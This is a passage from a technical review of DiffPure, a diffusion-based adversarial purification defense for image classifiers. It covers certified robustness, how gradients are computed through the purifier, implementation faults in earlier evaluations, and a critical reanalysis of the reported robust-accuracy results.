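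Kassis and colleagues also conclude that the attack targets the diffusion model "rather than the classifier". That conclusion depends on which of two equivalent formulas one uses for the gradient. In the formula with paths, the classifier only supplies a weight for each path. In the formula the attacker computes, the gradient passes back through the classifier first and then through the purifier.

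The theorem also doesn't show that the attack will succeed. The gradient might be tiny, or the search might stop at an image that the classifier still labels correctly most of the time. Experiments are needed to determine how far an attacker can steer DiffPure within a given budget. Kassis and colleagues argue from the results of their attacks that an attacker can steer it very far.

### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

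A provable guarantee is possible for a related defense called randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. Suppose the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change which label is most likely. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, for example, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires the top label to win about 97.7% of the noisy copies if all the others go to the runner-up. The share of test images with a correct label and a large enough radius is the certified accuracy. Unlike the robust accuracy measured with an attack, it is a lower bound, which no better attack can reduce.

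Ordinary classifiers do badly on images with this much noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) therefore put a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced that denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model. Their method finds the timestep at which (1 − α)/α equals the variance of the added noise, scales the noisy image by √α, and runs the network once to estimate the clean image.

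*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* denoises in a single step because classifiers were more accurate on the resulting images than on those from the full reverse process. Each reverse step adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original. The full process produced sharper images but invented details that sometimes belonged to another class.

DensePure runs a shortened, ten-step version of the reverse process 40 times on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. The copies then vote. In its experiments, using more steps raised certified accuracy with the first vote but lowered it without that vote. Xiao and colleagues also reran the method of Carlini and colleagues for comparison, and the table gives the certified accuracy of both methods in percent.

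| | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 76.7 | 63.0 | 32.1 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 13.1 |
| The same method, rerun by Xiao and colleagues | 73.8 | 56.2 | 31.0 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 19.0 |
| DensePure | 76.6 | 64.6 | 37.4 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 25.8 |

These results depend partly on classifiers pretrained on larger datasets. With a WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues reached 55.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Fine-tuning the WideResNet on denoised images raised this to 63.8%.

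The guarantees take a great deal of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 10,000 for each ImageNet image. At their reported speeds, certifying one image on one A100 graphics processor takes about two minutes for CIFAR-10 and more than four hours for ImageNet. DensePure runs the diffusion network 400 times per copy, so 10,000 copies would require four million runs. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reduced the computation by adding a little noise to the denoised image and taking a vote over the classifier's predictions, since extra classifier runs take much less computation than extra denoising. They report 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5.

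The certificates also apply to the ℓ2 norm, and their radii are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Changing every color value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 on the 0-to-1 scale used for these radii, while the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table is 1.0. For a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet image, a change of 4/255 produces a norm of 6.1, and the largest radius in the table is 3.0. Kassis and colleagues point out that an attack can exceed a certified radius and remain invisible.

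DiffPure has nearly the same ingredients as these defenses, but it classifies only one noisy copy. In effect, it returns a single vote instead of the result of the election. Smoothing theory does give a guarantee for a single vote. If a clean image gets the right label with probability P, a perturbation of ℓ2 norm r leaves that probability at no less than

Φ( Φ⁻¹(P) − r/σ )

At DiffPure's settings, this guarantee is too weak to be useful. For the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 at t* = 0.1, r/σ is 10.2. To guarantee even a 50% chance of the right label under attack, DiffPure would have to misclassify the clean image in fewer than about one in 10²⁴ runs. For the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 at t* = 0.075, r/σ is 3.9, and the same guarantee would require the right label on the clean image in more than 99.99% of runs. More noise would lower r/σ but also make clean images harder to classify.

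## Computing gradients through the purifier

DiffPure has no useful theoretical guarantee, so researchers have to measure its robustness with attacks. Strong attacks need the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input. Computing that loss involves about 100 runs of a large neural network, and differentiating through them in the obvious way takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Several methods avoid this problem, but they don't all give the same result. In one comparison by Lee and Kim, switching methods lowered DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 25 percentage points.

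### Why memory runs out

A gradient through a long computation follows the chain rule. Each denoising step turns an image x(t) into a slightly less noisy one, x(t − Δt). If the attacker already knows the gradient of the loss L with respect to the second image, the gradient with respect to the first is

∂L/∂x(t) = J(t)ᵀ · ∂L/∂x(t − Δt), where J(t) = I + ½ β(t) Δt [ I + 2 ∂s/∂x ]

Here I is the identity matrix, and ∂s/∂x contains the derivatives of the score network's outputs with respect to its inputs, evaluated at x(t). The fresh noise from the step does not appear in J(t), because adding a constant does not change the derivative. Backpropagation starts with the gradient at the purified image, applies the formula once per step and ends at the noisy image x(t*). Backpropagating through the noising half then only multiplies this gradient by √α(t*), which is 0.947 at t* = 0.1.

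For a CIFAR-10 image, ∂s/∂x has about 9.4 million entries. Automatic differentiation computes the product of this matrix with a vector in one backward pass through the network, without constructing the matrix itself. The backward pass uses the activations, which are the intermediate results that the network's layers produced when it ran on x(t). Backpropagation starts with the last denoising step, so an ordinary program stores the activations from every step, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps.

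In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that tracking gradients through five consecutive denoising steps took up to 25 GB of memory. Their 2 GB diffusion model works on 256-by-256-pixel images, as DiffPure's ImageNet model does. At four to five gigabytes per step, DiffPure's 150 steps on ImageNet would need roughly 700 GB. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, but memory still runs out quickly. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) could not reach 30 steps using ordinary backpropagation with batches of 16 images on an RTX A6000 graphics processor.

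An attacker could avoid backpropagation by changing one color value at a time and purifying the image again with the same noise. On CIFAR-10, a single gradient would take 3,072 extra purifications, or about nine hours at the speed Nie and colleagues measured. BPDA takes far less computation, but with the identity function as its stand-in, it replaces every J(t) with the identity matrix and so ignores how the network responds to the input. Testers of earlier purifiers had the same memory problem and settled for approximate gradients or attacks that use no gradients. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to get the full gradient.

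### The adjoint method

The adjoint method saves memory by discarding the denoising path and recomputing it backward from its end. A second variable tracks the gradient along the way. Physicists and control engineers had long used the method for ordinary differential equations, and *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2020) extended it to stochastic ones.

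The derivation is short. Write a(t) for the gradient ∂L/∂x(t), and f and g for the drift and diffusion coefficient of the reverse SDE. Then J(t) equals I − Δt ∂f/∂x, and the chain rule above becomes

a(t) = a(t − Δt) − Δt (∂f/∂x)ᵀ a(t − Δt)

Moving a(t − Δt) to the left, dividing by Δt and letting the steps shrink gives a differential equation for the gradient:

da/dt = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ a = ½ β(t) [ a + 2 (∂s/∂x)ᵀ a ]

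Ordinary backpropagation through the classifier gives the starting value a(0), which is the gradient of the loss at the purified image. Solving the equation from t = 0 to t* gives a(t*), and multiplying that by √α(t*) gives the gradient at the input.

To solve it, the program has to evaluate ∂s/∂x at x(t), which it has not kept. The adjoint method therefore solves for the image and the gradient together, in what Nie and colleagues call an augmented SDE:

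dx = f(x, t) dt − g(t) dw̃

da = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ a dt

Time now increases, whereas it decreased during purification. The first line undoes the denoising. Because dt has changed sign, the drift term reverses its earlier change, and the term with g subtracts the noise that purification added. This only works if w̃ contains the same random numbers as before, in reverse order, since new ones would lead to a different noisy image. Li and colleagues devised a way to regenerate the numbers from a single stored random seed.

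The gradient has no noise term because the strength of DiffPure's noise, g = √β(t), depends only on time and not on the image. If g varied with x, a small change to x would change the noise added at each step, and the second line would need a term with ∂g/∂x and dw̃. The noise still affects the gradient indirectly, by determining the images at which the program evaluates ∂s/∂x.

There are two conventions for integrating over random noise, Itô and Stratonovich. Li and colleagues show that simply reversing the terms of an equation works under the Stratonovich convention but can reconstruct the wrong path under Itô. DiffPure avoids this problem because its noise strength doesn't depend on the image, which makes the two conventions coincide.

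The proposition that Nie and colleagues published lacks the minus sign in the second line. The omission seems to be a slip in writing up the proof, where the sign should have changed along with the direction of time. It probably did not affect their experiments, which used the TorchSDE library to compute the gradients.

The program stores only one image, one gradient and the activations from one network evaluation at a time, and it deletes the activations before the next step. It therefore needs no more memory for 1,000 steps than for ten. But it doesn't save time, because it has to run the network again and do a backward pass at every step when computing the gradient.

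Li and colleagues also prove that the computed gradient approaches the true one as the step size goes to zero, if the drift and the noise strength are smooth enough. The proof covers the Euler–Maruyama solver that DiffPure uses, but it doesn't estimate the error at any particular step size, such as DiffPure's 0.001.

### A check with a known answer

Nie and colleagues tested the method on a problem whose true gradient they could calculate. In place of images, they used single numbers from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and variance σ₀². Such data stay Gaussian when noise is added, with variance σₜ² = 1 − (1 − σ₀²) α(t), so the exact score is −x/σₜ² and no network is necessary. The true gradient through the denoising half is

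∂x(0)/∂x(t*) = σ₀² √α / ( 1 − α + σ₀² α )

with α taken at t*. For σ₀² = 0.1 and t* = 0.1, α is 0.896. The numerator is then 0.0947 and the denominator 0.1933, which gives a gradient of 0.49. If the noisy number rises by 0.1, the purified number rises by only 0.049, because denoising pulls values toward the mean. The proposition as printed, without its minus sign, would give the reciprocal, 2.04.

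The test covered five variances from 0.01 to 1. The relative error of the adjoint gradient fell steadily as the steps became smaller, and at the same rate for every variance. Nie and colleagues concluded that the adjoint gradient closely matches the true gradient when the steps are small. In the example above, steps of 0.001 bring the error below 1%.

This is good evidence that the equations and the software are right, but weak evidence that the gradients are right for images. The score of Gaussian data is linear, so its derivative, −1/σₜ², is the same at every x, and the gradient equation doesn't depend on the path. A program could reconstruct every x(t) wrongly and still get the right gradient. With a deep network, the derivative changes from one image to the next, so an error in the path causes an error in the gradient. The gradient's direction is also much harder to get right for images.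 In one dimension it can only be up or down, but an ℓ∞ attack on a CIFAR-10 image uses the signs of all 3,072 components.

### How the reconstructed path drifts

The reconstruction would be exact if the steps were infinitely small. With finite steps, purification moves from x(t) to x(t − Δt) using the score at x(t). On the way back, x(t) isn't available yet, so the program uses the score at x(t − Δt) instead. The two images differ slightly, partly because of the random noise added between them, and so do their scores. The reconstructed x(t) is therefore slightly wrong, and the next step starts from it.

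Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE*, analyzed this error for ordinary differential equations defined by a neural network. They found that the errors of the forward and backward runs do not cancel in general. The leading terms never cancel for solvers of odd order, such as Euler's method, and cancel for solvers of even order only in the trivial case where the equation leaves its input unchanged. They also ran a standard solver forward and then backward on two examples, a textbook oscillator and an image transformed by a random convolution, and in both cases the backward run failed to retrace the forward one. *MALI* (2021), which also deals with ordinary differential equations, gives the same explanation for the adjoint method's errors and proposes a solver whose steps can be reversed accurately.

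Denoising probably makes the drift worse than it is in a typical equation. It draws different noisy inputs together, so running it backward pushes them apart and amplifies any reconstruction error made near the clean end. In the Gaussian example, such an error grows by a factor equal to the reciprocal of the gradient. The table gives the gradient and this factor at t* = 0.1 for the variances that Nie and colleagues used.

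| Variance of the data, σ₀² | True gradient | Growth of an error made at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 2.0 times |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 3.1 times |
| 0.01 | 0.084 | 12 times |

Photographs vary a lot in some respects, such as overall brightness, and hardly at all in others, such as fine random speckle. For a variance of 0.001, the factor is already about 110.

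Experiments on other systems suggest that the errors are large enough to matter. Zhuang and colleagues trained image classifiers built on differential equations. Those trained with gradients from a stored path made about half as many mistakes as those trained with the adjoint method. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) checked gradients against numerical differentiation and found the adjoint method generally less accurate than direct backpropagation. At common step sizes of 1/25 to 1/100, the error per dimension was small, but the total error could be considerable.

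Lee and Kim compared adjoint and exact gradients directly by running AutoAttack on SODEF, a differential-equation defense small enough for ordinary backpropagation. Its robust accuracy was 57.8% with adjoint gradients and 49.3% with exact ones. The same classifier without SODEF kept 53.7%, so the adjoint gradients made SODEF appear to raise robustness when it had lowered it.

Nie and colleagues' step-size check does not rule out such errors in DiffPure, because robust accuracy would also stay about the same if the gradients were poor at both step sizes, 0.001 and 0.0001.

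### Keeping the path

Storing the images x(t) instead of reconstructing them eliminates the drift and takes very little memory. At four bytes per value, the 100 intermediate states of a CIFAR-10 image occupy 1.2 megabytes, and the 150 states of a 256-by-256-pixel image occupy about 120 megabytes. The activations would take up far more memory, but the program can recompute them instead of storing them.

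Gradient checkpointing first purifies the image with gradient tracking off and saves every x(t). It then loads the saved input to the last denoising step and repeats that step with tracking on, which produces the activations for that step alone. It uses these activations to multiply the gradient by J(t)ᵀ, then deletes them. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches x(t*). This method requires one additional run of the purifier.

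Storing the path gives the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation, apart from rounding. This is the exact gradient of the 100-step program that the defender runs, whereas the adjoint method approximates the gradient of an idealized process with infinitely small steps. Zhuang and colleagues proposed storing the path this way for ordinary differential equations two years before DiffPure appeared.

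Kang and colleagues adapted checkpointing to diffusion purifiers and called it segment-wise forwarding-backwarding, where each segment is a single step. Automatic differentiation needs a single number to differentiate, so their program multiplies each value of the step's output by the matching value of the gradient a, which it has already computed, and adds up the products. The derivative of this sum with respect to the step's input is J(t)ᵀ a. They also process the noising half one step at a time, although DiffPure's closed form makes this unnecessary. On the processor that had failed before 30 steps, memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps.

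Kang and colleagues also add a second loss at intermediate steps, because they worry that the gradient may vanish or explode through thousands of layers. Checkpointing cannot prevent this. Shrinking the gradient evenly would do little harm to an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the signs, but shrinking it more in some directions than in others could still make the search harder. According to Kassis and colleagues, the published attack used segment-wise gradients only on a DDPM version of the defense and kept the adjoint method for DiffPure itself. If so, its results on DiffPure show the effect of the second loss, not of exact gradients.

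### Shortening the path

Lee and Kim avoid the memory problem by differentiating a shorter computation, the surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in different numbers of steps, as DDIM does. The attacker therefore adds noise up to the usual t*, removes it in, say, 10 steps instead of 100, and backpropagates through all 10 in the ordinary way. The attacker uses the surrogate process only to compute gradients, and the finished adversarial example is still tested against the full purifier.

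The surrogate gradient is the exact gradient of a slightly different purifier. Its usefulness depends on how similarly the two purifiers respond to small changes in the input. Because the surrogate process has fewer steps, its gradient is faster to compute than the full gradient and has less randomness to average out. Lee and Kim recommend backpropagating through the full process when memory allows, and otherwise using the surrogate process rather than the adjoint method.

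Kassis and colleagues see little reason to use the surrogate now that checkpointing is available. The surrogate still has to store the activations of its 10 or so steps, while checkpointing stores those of only one. The surrogate is faster, but they argue that this hardly helps a real attacker, who can prepare adversarial examples in advance. The time saved may matter more to researchers who have to attack hundreds of images. Exact gradients gave a somewhat stronger attack than the surrogate in Kassis and colleagues' own comparison.

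### Faults in earlier code

Checkpointing is exact only if the second run of each step is identical to the first. Kassis and colleagues concluded that all the earlier implementations they examined had problems, which they corrected in a software module called DiffGrad.

The fault with the largest measured effect on DiffPure involves the time t, which the score network takes as input along with the image. The TorchSDE library stores t in a different number format from ordinary Python code. If the checkpointing code uses the ordinary format for t, tiny rounding differences build up, and the network gets slightly different times in the two runs. Kassis and colleagues computed the gradient for one CIFAR-10 image with and without the fault, using the same noise. The relative error (the length of the difference divided by the length of the correct gradient) exceeded 90% from t* = 0.03 onward and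 reached 100% at DiffPure's usual setting of t* = 0.1.

Kassis and colleagues interpret the relative error of 100% as a gradient almost at right angles to the correct one, which would be useless to an attacker. The error alone doesn't establish this, because two gradients of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees also have a relative error of 100%, and following the wrong one would still increase the loss. It is also uncertain how many earlier tests had the fault, since Kassis and colleagues say only that several "likely" used TorchSDE.

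DiffHammer, a later attack on diffusion purifiers, used the surrogate process and had a similar mismatch. Its code ran the purifier with small steps and saved the images, but computed gradients as if the steps between them had been larger, so the gradients were correct for neither process. With DiffHammer's settings, which made the larger steps twice the size of the small ones, the error was about as large as the correct gradient.

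Other faults matter less for DiffPure. When graphics software repeats a step, it may choose a different algorithm for the same convolution, but this changed the gradient by less than one part in 10,000. Failing to replay the random noise is harmless in DiffPure as long as the program has saved the images, because J(t) depends on the noise only through them. Both faults matter more in a guided purifier such as GDMP, where the input also affects every denoising step through the guidance. Earlier attacks left this influence out of the gradient, and on one image the resulting error was more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient.

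EOT also needs enough runs to give an accurate average. Earlier tests typically used 10 to 20, partly because standard attack software processes them one after another. Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient for one CIFAR-10 image 20 times, with new noise each time, and measured the spread of the results. They repeated this for different numbers of runs. The spread fell quickly at first and leveled off at around 64 runs. In theory, the random error with 64 runs is about 40% of the error with 10.

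They regard 10 runs as a workable minimum and recommend at least 64 when accuracy is critical. DiffGrad makes this practical by purifying many copies of an image at once. On an A100 GPU, averaging the gradient over 128 runs takes about 53 seconds, which is about 41 times faster than doing the runs one after another at about 17 seconds each.

A simple way to find most of these faults is to compare each image the program recomputes while going back through the steps with the one it saved during purification. If every pair matches exactly, automatic differentiation is working on the same computation that produced the purified image. Kassis and colleagues made this comparison for every step of DiffGrad and found only exact matches. The comparison does not reveal missing guidance terms, which they had to derive separately, but DiffPure has no guidance terms.

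## The robustness the authors reported

The adjoint method let Nie and colleagues attack DiffPure with AutoAttack, the usual test for adversarially trained classifiers. DiffPure matched or beat the best earlier defenses in almost every comparison. The team presented the results in July 2022 at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

### How the tests worked

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, scores its entries with AutoAttack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) that the ranking excludes randomized models because a standardized test may not measure their robustness accurately. DiffPure is randomized, so it was ineligible. Nie and colleagues instead used leading models from the ranking as baselines and ran the attacks themselves.

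Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on a fixed set of 512 randomly chosen test images, which they used for both DiffPure and the baselines they re-ran. They measured standard accuracy on the full test sets. In their code repository, they recommend averaging over three runs with different random numbers, and the ± figures in the tables below show the spread between runs.

They ran both the RAND and the STANDARD version of AutoAttack and reported the lower robust accuracy, because in a few cases STANDARD left fewer images correctly classified than RAND did. This is stricter than using RAND alone but more lenient than requiring each image to withstand both versions, because the two may fool the classifier on different images.

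For EOT, they averaged each gradient over 20 runs. They had tried several numbers and looked for the point where robust accuracy stopped falling. It leveled off at five runs under ℓ∞ attacks and at 20 under StAdv, and under ℓ2 attacks the number of runs seemed to make no difference. They concluded that 20 was enough for all three. That may have been enough to average out the randomness, but averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share. If the method for computing gradients is biased, robust accuracy will still level off, but at too high a value.

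To check whether 512 images were enough, Nie and colleagues compared the baselines' results on the subset with the figures in RobustBench. Of 25 results, 16 differed by less than 1.5 points, and the largest difference was 3.0. They also wrote that the methods kept their relative order, which is true except that two of the ℓ2 baselines swapped places.

However, ten of the 11 baselines did better on the subset than on the full test set under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, and the average gain was 1.2 points. All four re-run ImageNet baselines also did better, by an average of 1.6 points. The subset is probably a little easier, so DiffPure's ℓ∞ results may be about a point too high for this reason alone.

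The random choice of test images adds more uncertainty. With 512 images, a robust accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about two points. The ± figures don't include this error, because all three runs used the same images. Comparing methods on the same subset cancels some of it, since easy images help every defense, but a lead of one or two points is still weak evidence that one method is better.

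### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table lists standard accuracy and then robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The baselines are the adversarially trained models with the highest robust accuracy in each group. "Extra data" means training images from outside CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design, and WideResNet-70-16 is larger.

| Attack and classifier | DiffPure, standard | DiffPure, robust | Best baseline without extra data | Best baseline with extra data |
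|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02 ± 0.21 | 70.64 ± 0.39 | 87.50 / 65.24 | 89.48 / 62.70 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | 90.07 ± 0.97 | 71.29 ± 0.55 | 88.74 / 66.60 | 92.23 / 68.56 |
| ℓ2 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03 ± 0.35 | 78.58 ± 0.40 | 91.79 / 78.32 | 92.23 / 77.93 |
| ℓ2 0.5, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.68 ± 0.56 | 80.60 ± 0.57 | 92.41 / 80.86 | 95.74 / 81.44 |

Under ℓ∞ attacks, DiffPure beat the baselines without extra data by 5.4 and 4.7 points, and it also beat those with extra data. The strongest ℓ∞ baselines without extra data were trained partly on generated images, and their creators found that images from diffusion models worked best. So a diffusion model can contribute to robustness either while the classifier is training or when it is in use, and in these tests applying it during use looked better.

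Under ℓ2 attacks, the result was a tie. DiffPure was 0.26 points ahead with the smaller classifier and 0.26 behind with the larger one, a difference of about one image in 512. Still, each baseline had been trained for the kind of attack it faced, while DiffPure used the same diffusion model and an ordinary classifier throughout, changing only t*.

On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, DiffPure led with all three classifiers.

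| Classifier | DiffPure, standard | DiffPure, robust | Best baseline, standard | Best baseline, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.79 ± 0.43 | 40.93 ± 1.96 | 64.02 | 37.89 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16 ± 0.75 | 44.39 ± 0.95 | 68.46 | 39.25 |
| DeiT-S | 73.63 ± 0.62 | 43.18 ± 1.27 | 66.50 | 35.50 |

The smallest lead, 3.0 points with ResNet-50, is not much larger than the spread between runs, and most of it comes from better accuracy on clean images. Dividing robust by standard accuracy gives 60% for DiffPure and 59% for the baseline, so the attack made both misclassify about the same share of the images they had classified correctly.

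The largest lead, 7.7 points with DeiT-S, is less certain than it looks. Nie and colleagues copied the baseline's figures from the paper that introduced it instead of attacking the model on their own subset, where the other ImageNet baselines had gained 1.6 points on average. They also point out that training recipes for convolutional networks don't directly apply to vision transformers such as DeiT-S. The baseline may therefore have been weak, but purification can protect a transformer without a new recipe, which is a real advantage.

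A more serious problem, in both tables, is that AutoAttack got exact gradients for the adversarially trained classifiers through ordinary backpropagation but had to use the adjoint method for DiffPure. All the robust accuracies are upper bounds, but the baselines' bounds are probably much closer to the true values. A five-point lead could therefore come from a better defense or from a weaker attack. Later groups that used other gradients measured only 45 to 53% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

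### Attacks the baselines had not trained on

Nie and colleagues expected purification to help most against unfamiliar attacks. They tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and StAdv attacks, using the same t* of 0.125 for all three. The table compares DiffPure with classifiers trained on one of the three attacks and with two methods meant to protect against attacks not seen in training. The first, perceptual adversarial training, uses a measure of how different two images look to limit the attacker. The second, Adv. CRAIG, speeds up adversarial training by using selected subsets of the data.

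| Defense | Clean images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| Adv. CRAIG | 83.2 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 49.6 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

DiffPure had the highest accuracy in every column. Its lead over the two general methods was at least 30 points under ℓ∞ attacks, 36 under ℓ2 and 5.4 under StAdv. It also beat each specialized classifier on the attack that classifier was built for. For StAdv, though, the margin was only 1.1 points, and DiffPure's results varied by 0.7 points between runs.

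The ℓ∞ comparison overstates DiffPure's lead, because the classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept only 49.0% accuracy here, while the best WideResNet-28-10 baseline in the earlier table kept 65.2%. DiffPure scored about 70% with either architecture, so the lead shrinks from 21 points to about five against the stronger baseline. All the baseline figures come from earlier papers, not from new tests on the 512 images.

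The ℓ2 column is also in some doubt. The paper gives the budget as 1, in line with the earlier work, but Nie and colleagues give 0.5 in their conference slides. This may be an error in the slides, but if they did use 0.5, DiffPure faced a weaker attack than the baselines, and the 36-point lead would not be a fair comparison.

### Comparison with other purifiers

Nie and colleagues used BPDA with EOT to compare DiffPure with other purifiers. They chose it because most earlier purifiers contain an optimization or sampling loop, which they considered an obstacle to AutoAttack but not to BPDA.

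On CIFAR-10, with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.4% at t* = 0.1 and 77.4% at t* = 0.075. ADP, the score-based purifier, was next best at 70.0%. An energy-based purifier reached 54.9%, the defense that masks and reconstructs images 15%, and PixelDefend 9%.

The second-place figure, for ADP, was already out of date. Earlier in 2022, Croce and colleagues had shown that attacking ADP doesn't require BPDA, because ADP's loop consists of ordinary network evaluations that software can differentiate. They ran ten steps of Auto-PGD with real gradients, averaging each gradient over 200 runs, and ADP's robust accuracy fell from the 69.7% its creators had reported to 33.7%. BPDA had overstated ADP's robustness by 36 points, so there was little reason to trust it for DiffPure.

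DiffPure's own results also suggest that BPDA is a weak attack. At t* = 0.1, the defense kept 81.4% accuracy under BPDA but 70.6% under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim later repeated the BPDA test and got 81.45%, so the result is reproducible.

On CelebA-HQ, the budget was 16/255 and the purifiers included two image generators, NVAE and StyleGAN2. NVAE is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. StyleGAN2 is a GAN that generates faces, and it purifies an image by reproducing it from a code. Nie and colleagues found that code with an encoder network, by step-by-step optimization, or with an encoder followed by optimization. The table gives standard and then robust accuracy for the eyeglasses and smile classifiers.

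| Purifier | Eyeglasses | Smiling |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 99.43 / 0.00 | 93.55 / 0.00 |
| StyleGAN2, optimization | 97.76 / 10.80 | 93.49 / 3.41 |
| StyleGAN2, encoder and optimization | 99.37 / 26.37 | 93.68 / 0.78 |
| StyleGAN2, encoder | 93.95 / 75.00 | 90.55 / 40.40 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.4 | 93.87 / 89.47 | 89.78 / 55.73 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.5 | 93.77 / 90.63 | 87.62 / 59.12 |

The purifiers with the best standard accuracy were among the least robust, probably because a generator that can reproduce a face in fine detail also reproduces much of the perturbation. The encoder alone gives a rougher copy, which loses some of the perturbation along with some of the face. DiffPure also discards detail, by covering it with noise.

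DiffPure's result on smiles is less impressive than its lead of nearly 19 points suggests. The classifier chooses between two labels, so random guessing would get about half the images right under any attack, and DiffPure's best accuracy under attack was 59%. The CelebA-HQ comparison also used only BPDA, so it doesn't show how either classifier would perform against an attack that uses gradients through the purifier.

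### Checks for misleading gradients

Nie and colleagues knew that a purifier can mislead gradient attacks, and they ran extra tests from a checklist by Croce and colleagues. Croce and colleagues had re-evaluated nine defenses that run an iterative procedure on each input, including ADP, and found every one less robust than originally reported. In the checklist, they recommend transferring attacks from the unprotected classifier, trying attacks that use no gradients, and confirming that attacks built for the defense are stronger than generic ones.

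The next table gives DiffPure's accuracy in these tests. The CIFAR-10 classifier is WideResNet-28-10 and the ImageNet classifier is ResNet-50.

| Test | Clean images | Transferred AutoAttack | Square Attack | AutoAttack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 89.02 | 89.58 | 85.42 | 70.64 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 91.03 | 90.37 | 88.02 | 78.58 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 67.79 | 67.01 | 62.88 | 40.93 |

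For the transfer test, Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone, which reduced its accuracy to zero, and then gave the resulting images to DiffPure. Purification removed nearly all of the attack's effect. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, accuracy was even slightly higher than on clean images, probably because the subset was easier.

This is good evidence that DiffPure stops attackers who don't know about it, though it may overstate the protection somewhat. Croce and colleagues warn that AutoAttack is not the best source of images for transfer, because once it finds a wrong answer, it does not increase the classifier's confidence in that answer. The images may only barely fool the classifier, and a small change could undo the attack.

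Square Attack tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the classifier's scores closer to an error. It reduced the unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0.33% under the ℓ∞ budget and 21.4% under the ℓ2 budget, and the ImageNet classifier's to 9.25%. It achieved little against DiffPure. Nie and colleagues concluded that the results "directly show DiffPure's insensitivity to gradient masking", which is another name for obfuscated gradients.

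They reasoned that an attacker with gradients knows more than one without, and so should do better. If Square Attack had beaten AutoAttack, something would have been wrong with the gradients. Athalye and colleagues list a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one among the warning signs of obfuscated gradients, together with one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and attacks with an unlimited budget that still fail on some images. But they add that a defense may have obfuscated gradients without showing any of these signs.

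The test was especially easy for DiffPure to pass. Square Attack keeps or rejects each change to an image based on the model's scores, and DiffPure's scores vary from run to run even on the same image. The attack can therefore keep a useless change or reject a good one by chance. This randomness alone could account for much of the attack's failure.

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, the comparison with Square Attack would have revealed a problem with the gradients only if the gradient attack had left more than 85.4% of images correctly classified. Even a poor gradient can push accuracy below that, as long as it points roughly the right way. When Lee and Kim later attacked DiffPure with PGD, its accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with gradients from the surrogate process. Both results are well below 85.4%, so either set of gradients would have passed the check, although the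 surrogate gradients made the attack far stronger. The transfer test has the same weakness, with a threshold of 89.6%.

Nie and colleagues also attacked the diffusion model alone, using Auto-PGD to maximize the mean squared error between the input and the purified image. Under the ℓ∞ budget, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 85.04% against this attack and 75.91% when Auto-PGD attacked the purifier and classifier together. Under the ℓ2 budget, the figures were 90.82% and 84.83%.

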